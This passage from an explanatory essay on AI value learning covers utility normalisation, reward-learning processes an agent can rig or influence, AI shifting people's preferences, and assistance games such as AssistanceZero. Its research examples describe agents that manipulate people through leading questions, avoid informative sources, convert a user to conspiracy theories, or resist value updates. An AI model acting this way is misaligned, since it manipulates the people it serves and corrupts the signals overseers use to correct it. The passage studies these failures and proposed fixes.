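*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes the same problem for an agent that doesn't know which moral theory is right. If one theory's utilities are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second theory's numbers are a million times larger and it gets far too much weight. The paper questions whether any common scale exists for theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology. It suggests combining comparable theories into one, then finding another way to decide between it and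 the rest.

With a single person and a single choice model, β sets the unit of utility. If β is 1, someone who preferred tea by 1,000 points would almost never make coffee, so the ten-day record rules that candidate out. The enlarged tea function fits the record as well as the original only if its β is 0.001. Using the same β for every candidate therefore means assuming that the person is equally careful whichever candidate is true. This assumption is reasonable for two drinks, but it can't be made when the candidates come from different choice models or describe different people.

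A simple alternative is to scale every candidate utility function to the range 0 to 1, as Hibbard does, which assumes that the gap between the best and worst outcomes matters equally under every candidate. Another option is to give every function the same spread. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) measures how far apart two reward functions are after shifting and rescaling each to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over a chosen set of situations. A learner that averaged candidates after rescaling them this way would assume that those situations, taken together, matter as much under one candidate as under any other.

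These two methods can disagree. Suppose a kitchen has coffee, tea, juice and water. Candidate utility function A, with probability 0.48, gives 1 point to coffee and 0 to the rest. Candidate B, with probability 0.52, gives 1 point each to tea and juice and 0 to the rest. Both functions already run from 0 to 1, so scaling by range changes nothing and tea beats coffee by 0.52 to 0.48. But A has a standard deviation of 0.433 and B has one of 0.5, and dividing by these makes coffee win by 1.11 to 1.04. If we remove juice and water, the standard deviations are equal and tea wins again. When we scale by standard deviation, the choice between coffee and tea can therefore depend on which other drinks are available.

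*STARC* (2023) tests how well various measures of distance between reward functions correlate with regret. In one set of results, the correlation ranges from −0.05 to 0.63, depending on how the researchers rescaled the functions and measured the distance.

*MORAL* (2022), which learns from several experts, divides each expert's inferred reward function by the total reward that the expert's own policy earns. This treats all the experts as equally well off under their own policies, but it makes the result depend on where zero is set on each reward scale. Someone who gives coffee 1 and tea 0 earns 10 points from ten days of coffee. If we write the same preference as 10 and 9, the total is 100, and after the division the gap between the drinks counts for a tenth as much. The method then learns how to weight the reward functions from people's comparisons of outcomes, so the division mainly keeps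 a single comparison from changing the estimated weights too much.

Fixing the zero point of a utility function doesn't fix its unit. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a general convention for fixing the zero point, which requires a chosen action, or an average over actions, to have a known reward in every state. If the chosen action is having tea and its reward is set to 0, that reward stays at 0 when the whole function is multiplied by 1,000.

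A cautious learner needs a common zero point as well as a common unit for its candidate utility functions. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) points out that averaging over the candidates ignores uncertainty, because the learner plans as if it were certain of their mean. The paper plans for bad cases instead. Suppose candidate A gives coffee 1 and tea 0, candidate B gives coffee 0 and tea 0.5, and the learner chooses the drink with the higher worst-case value. If we add 10 to both of B's numbers, the worst case for each drink comes from A, and coffee wins by 1 to 0. If we instead add 10 to both of A's numbers, the worst case comes from B, and tea wins by 0.5 to 0. To prevent these arbitrary constants from changing the choice, the paper measures every candidate's reward relative to a reference, such as the agent's initial state. The agent then tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree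 strongly.

Where possible, it would be better to replace these conventions with prices the person has revealed, like those that linked Miriam's values. However, this assumes that a pound is worth the same under every candidate.

### Influencing the answer

Even with a common unit, the learner can still prefer some answers to others. Suppose it makes excellent coffee and poor tea, so it scores 10 for giving coffee to somebody who wants coffee, 4 for giving tea to somebody who wants tea, and 0 for the wrong drink. If it asks "What would you like?", it expects each answer half the time, so its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If it asks "Coffee as usual?", 95 per cent of people say yes. If P₂ is calculated by taking answers at face value, the expected score is then 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7, so under Dewey's rule the learner asks the leading question.

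Obeying the axioms of probability isn't enough to prevent this, although Dewey's footnote about well-behaved distributions suggests that it can't happen. The axioms do guarantee that a learner can't expect its evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) derives this guarantee from Bayes' rule, which implies that the average of the probabilities after each possible answer must equal the probability before the answer.

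This guarantee applies to each action separately. After the open question, the average probability of coffee is 0.5, which equals its probability given that the learner asks openly. After the nudge, the average is 0.95, which equals its probability given that the learner nudges. The two averages can differ without violating the axioms, just as a lamp can be more likely to be on if you press the switch.

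The extra condition is that the learner's choice of action must not change the average. For every candidate u and every action a,

average of P₂(u) after taking a = P₂(u) now

Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics". In the example, P₂ meets the condition if it treats the person's wish as a fact that the question can't alter, and correctly models how the question affects the answer. If 95 per cent of people say yes whatever they want, then a yes is no evidence, and the probability of coffee stays at 0.5. The learner would then make coffee and expect 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is less than the 7 it gets by asking openly.

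Even this condition is too weak. Armstrong's example, from an Eddie Izzard sketch, is an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It can do the easier task three times or the harder one once, and will find out which is easier before it acts. If each goal is equally likely to be right, it plans to do the easier task and expects to score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source is about to reveal that the right goal is the harder one. If the agent listened, it would do the harder task and score only 1, so it avoids the source. The condition still holds, because the average probability of each goal is 0.5 whether or not the agent listens. But if killing happens to be easier, listening lowers the probability that killing is right from 0.5 to 0. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, but admits that it isn't clear how to build such an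 agent or whether the requirement is too strong to be useful.

Armstrong and colleagues later developed two related properties. A learning process is "unriggable" if the agent's actions do not change the average reward function it produces. It is "uninfluenceable" if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, as when the parents of the child choosing a career always agree. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent may still be able to manipulate an unriggable one.

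In their example, an agent is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, it plays white and gets a point if white wins. If it lands tails, it plays black and gets a point if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stronger condition rules this out, because the swap changes which reward function is right when the coin lands heads.

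A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose the child's mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that being a banker is worth 10 points and being a doctor 1. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process leads to sacrifices like this under some relabelling of its reward functions.

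They also tested a version of this example on a small grid, where each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and the father is closer to the agent than the mother. The ordinary learner adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and gives the two careers equal weight if it asks neither. The other learner's goal is the answer the mother would give if the agent went straight to her, and the researchers treated this as the correct goal.

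| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Reward it expects | Its reward by the correct goal | Reward of the other learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, both careers equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

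In the first two rows, both learners know in advance what each parent will say. The ordinary learner wastes time asking a question in the first row and avoids an unwelcome answer in the second.

The second learner illustrates a general fix, which is to define the goal as what the learning process would have produced under some default policy. In an analogy from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximise "the reward that will be written in this envelope in an hour" can write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to what people would have written had they never switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope. But the designers must decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable.

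Armstrong also proposes compensating the agent for changes in its utility function. When it switches from u to v, its new utility is

v − (expected v after the switch) + (expected u without the switch)

If the agent's present goal is worth 6, switching to coffee gives an expected value of 10 − 10 + 6 = 6, and switching to tea gives 4 − 4 + 6 = 6. The agent therefore gains nothing by nudging the person, but it also gains nothing by asking and has no reason to keep its own updating mechanism working. It would even sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain now.

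### Dating the values

A nudge can also change what the person wants. Somebody who liked both drinks equally may come to prefer coffee after being asked "Coffee as usual?" on enough mornings. The learner's inference that the person wants coffee would then be correct, even though the learner caused the preference.

Hibbard and Kosoy both use the person's values from before the AI could influence them, which removes the AI's incentive to change those values. Hibbard also fixes the list of people, because the AI could otherwise raise its score by creating new people who are easier to please.

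The drawback is that the learner may ignore a person's good reasons for changing their mind. How serious this is depends on what changed. Suppose the person gives up coffee after learning that it raises their blood pressure. A learner that recorded "likes coffee" will keep pouring it, but one that recorded "wants to be healthy" and kept the person's beliefs separate can switch to tea, because the new information changes what serves the old value. If the person instead starts to care about something new for its own sake, such as the welfare of coffee growers, the old values may give the learner no reason to care about it too.

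*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem by giving a person a different reward function for each "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it +100. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he makes them gets a positive total after three steps (−100 + 100 + 100 = 100), so it converts him.

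Using Bob's initial values prevents this if he starts out disliking the theories. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his values, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he happens to lose interest, it will try to convert him back.

An AI that serves the values a person held at a particular time may still change those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then rates every step at −10. Changing his values is not the AI's objective, but they change as a side effect of giving him what he wanted.

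Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them.

| What the AI maximises or requires | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's rating at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| The person's rating at the end | Rewards this even more, because earlier objections don't count |
| The rating by the person's initial values | Can lock those values in, or lead to a life the person hates |
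| The rating by the values the person would have had without the AI | Gives up any improvement on those values, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| The rating at each moment, without altering how the person's values develop | May leave the AI doing almost nothing |
| The rating of the next step only | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| The rating by one privileged set of values | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it can still change the person |
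| At least as good as inaction by every set of values the person could reach | Often only inaction qualifies |

These small examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the AI already knows every reward function and how its actions change them, so better inference wouldn't prevent these failures. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when someone's preferences change.

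One compromise is to update the utility function periodically. Hibbard considers this as a way to keep up with people as they change and to include those born later, but warns that letting the function evolve could be risky. An agent that judges the future by people's current values has a reason to stop them from changing before the next update. Carroll and colleagues also note that retraining on someone's current preferences doesn't help if that person is a conspiracy theorist who wants to remain one.

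### Assistance games

So far, the learner has inferred a utility function from a record and then acted on it. In an assistance game, it learns and acts at the same time, alongside the person. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game between a human and a robot with these rules:

- The reward function depends on a parameter θ, which never changes. The human knows θ and the robot doesn't.
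- Both know the prior probabilities of the possible values of θ.
- At each step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other chose.
- Both receive the same reward, which is the human's.

The robot's objective is for the human to be well off, and it learns about θ because this helps it achieve that objective. Watching somebody make coffee every morning therefore doesn't give the robot the goal of getting coffee for itself.

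The human also has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ is the value of a staple, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples and earns 1.02 points by making two, or 1 point by making one of each. But a robot that sees two staples and assumes the human was only maximising immediate reward will infer an average θ of 0.25 and make 90 staples, which are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 points. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 points, so the human should give up 0.02 points now to gain 4.1 later.

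When both players take this into account, the human makes one of each if θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. At the lower limit, making two staples yields 92(1 − θ) points in total, which equals the 51 points from making one of each.

If the person in the kitchen knew that a learner was watching, they might have chosen the two teas to show that they like some variety. A choice model that assumes the person thinks nobody is watching would miss this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the effect of teaching on purpose in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. A robot using maximum-entropy inference learned more from demonstrations meant to teach than from ones that just collected the most reward.

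Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) also prove that the robot in a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ, the parameters of the human's reward function, not the whole history. This makes the game much easier to solve, though still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor and drops the assumption that the human is rational, but the designers must still supply some other model of the human's choices.

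### AssistanceZero in Minecraft

Earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The person can see a plan of the house, but the assistant can't. Each correct change to a block earns both players a point, and each incorrect change loses them one.

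An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network takes in what has happened so far and predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as a chess program does.

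The researchers needed a simulated person to train the assistant with, so they recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models with their behavior. The table shows four of the models. Prediction error is the cross-entropy for people building alone, and lower is better.

| Model of the person | Prediction error | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
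| Reinforcement learning, approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planning for maximum reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | n/a | 80% |

The two models that assume near-rational choice predicted people worst, and assistants trained with them were the least helpful. The evidence comes from only one game and five people, but it is direct evidence that assuming near-rational choice, as much of inverse reinforcement learning does, can produce a worse assistant.

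Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used the combined model. In 1,000 simulated games with houses it had never seen, the assistant reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179 and built 26 per cent of the house itself. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3 per cent and saved the person four actions.

Sixteen people then each built a house five times, first for practice and then, in varying orders, alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human helper's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

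These experiments make progress on acting under uncertainty. The assistant starts with work that almost any house needs, such as digging the foundation, and leaves the details until it has seen more. The experiments also show that a choice model learned from a few recordings can be useful. But the researchers could learn that model because they knew what each person was trying to achieve, as in the earlier experiments with known rewards.

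The rules of the game settle the other problems in advance. The assistant knows which player is the person and which movements are actions, and it learns from the training houses what kinds of goal to expect. Every correct block is worth 1 point under any plan, so all the candidate goals share a unit. In the paperclip game, the values of a paperclip and a staple always add up to 1, which has the same effect. The goal is on the person's screen from the start and never changes, so the assistant can't gain by persuading them to want a simpler house. If the assistant could change the plan and were scored against the new one, it could gain by nudging the person.

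Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the chatbot had completed the task. The chatbot would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and less reason to deceive the user, because the judge could read the description. This would suit a request to fix a computer program better than a request for career advice, because people seeking advice often work out what they want during the conversation, partly in response to what the adviser says.
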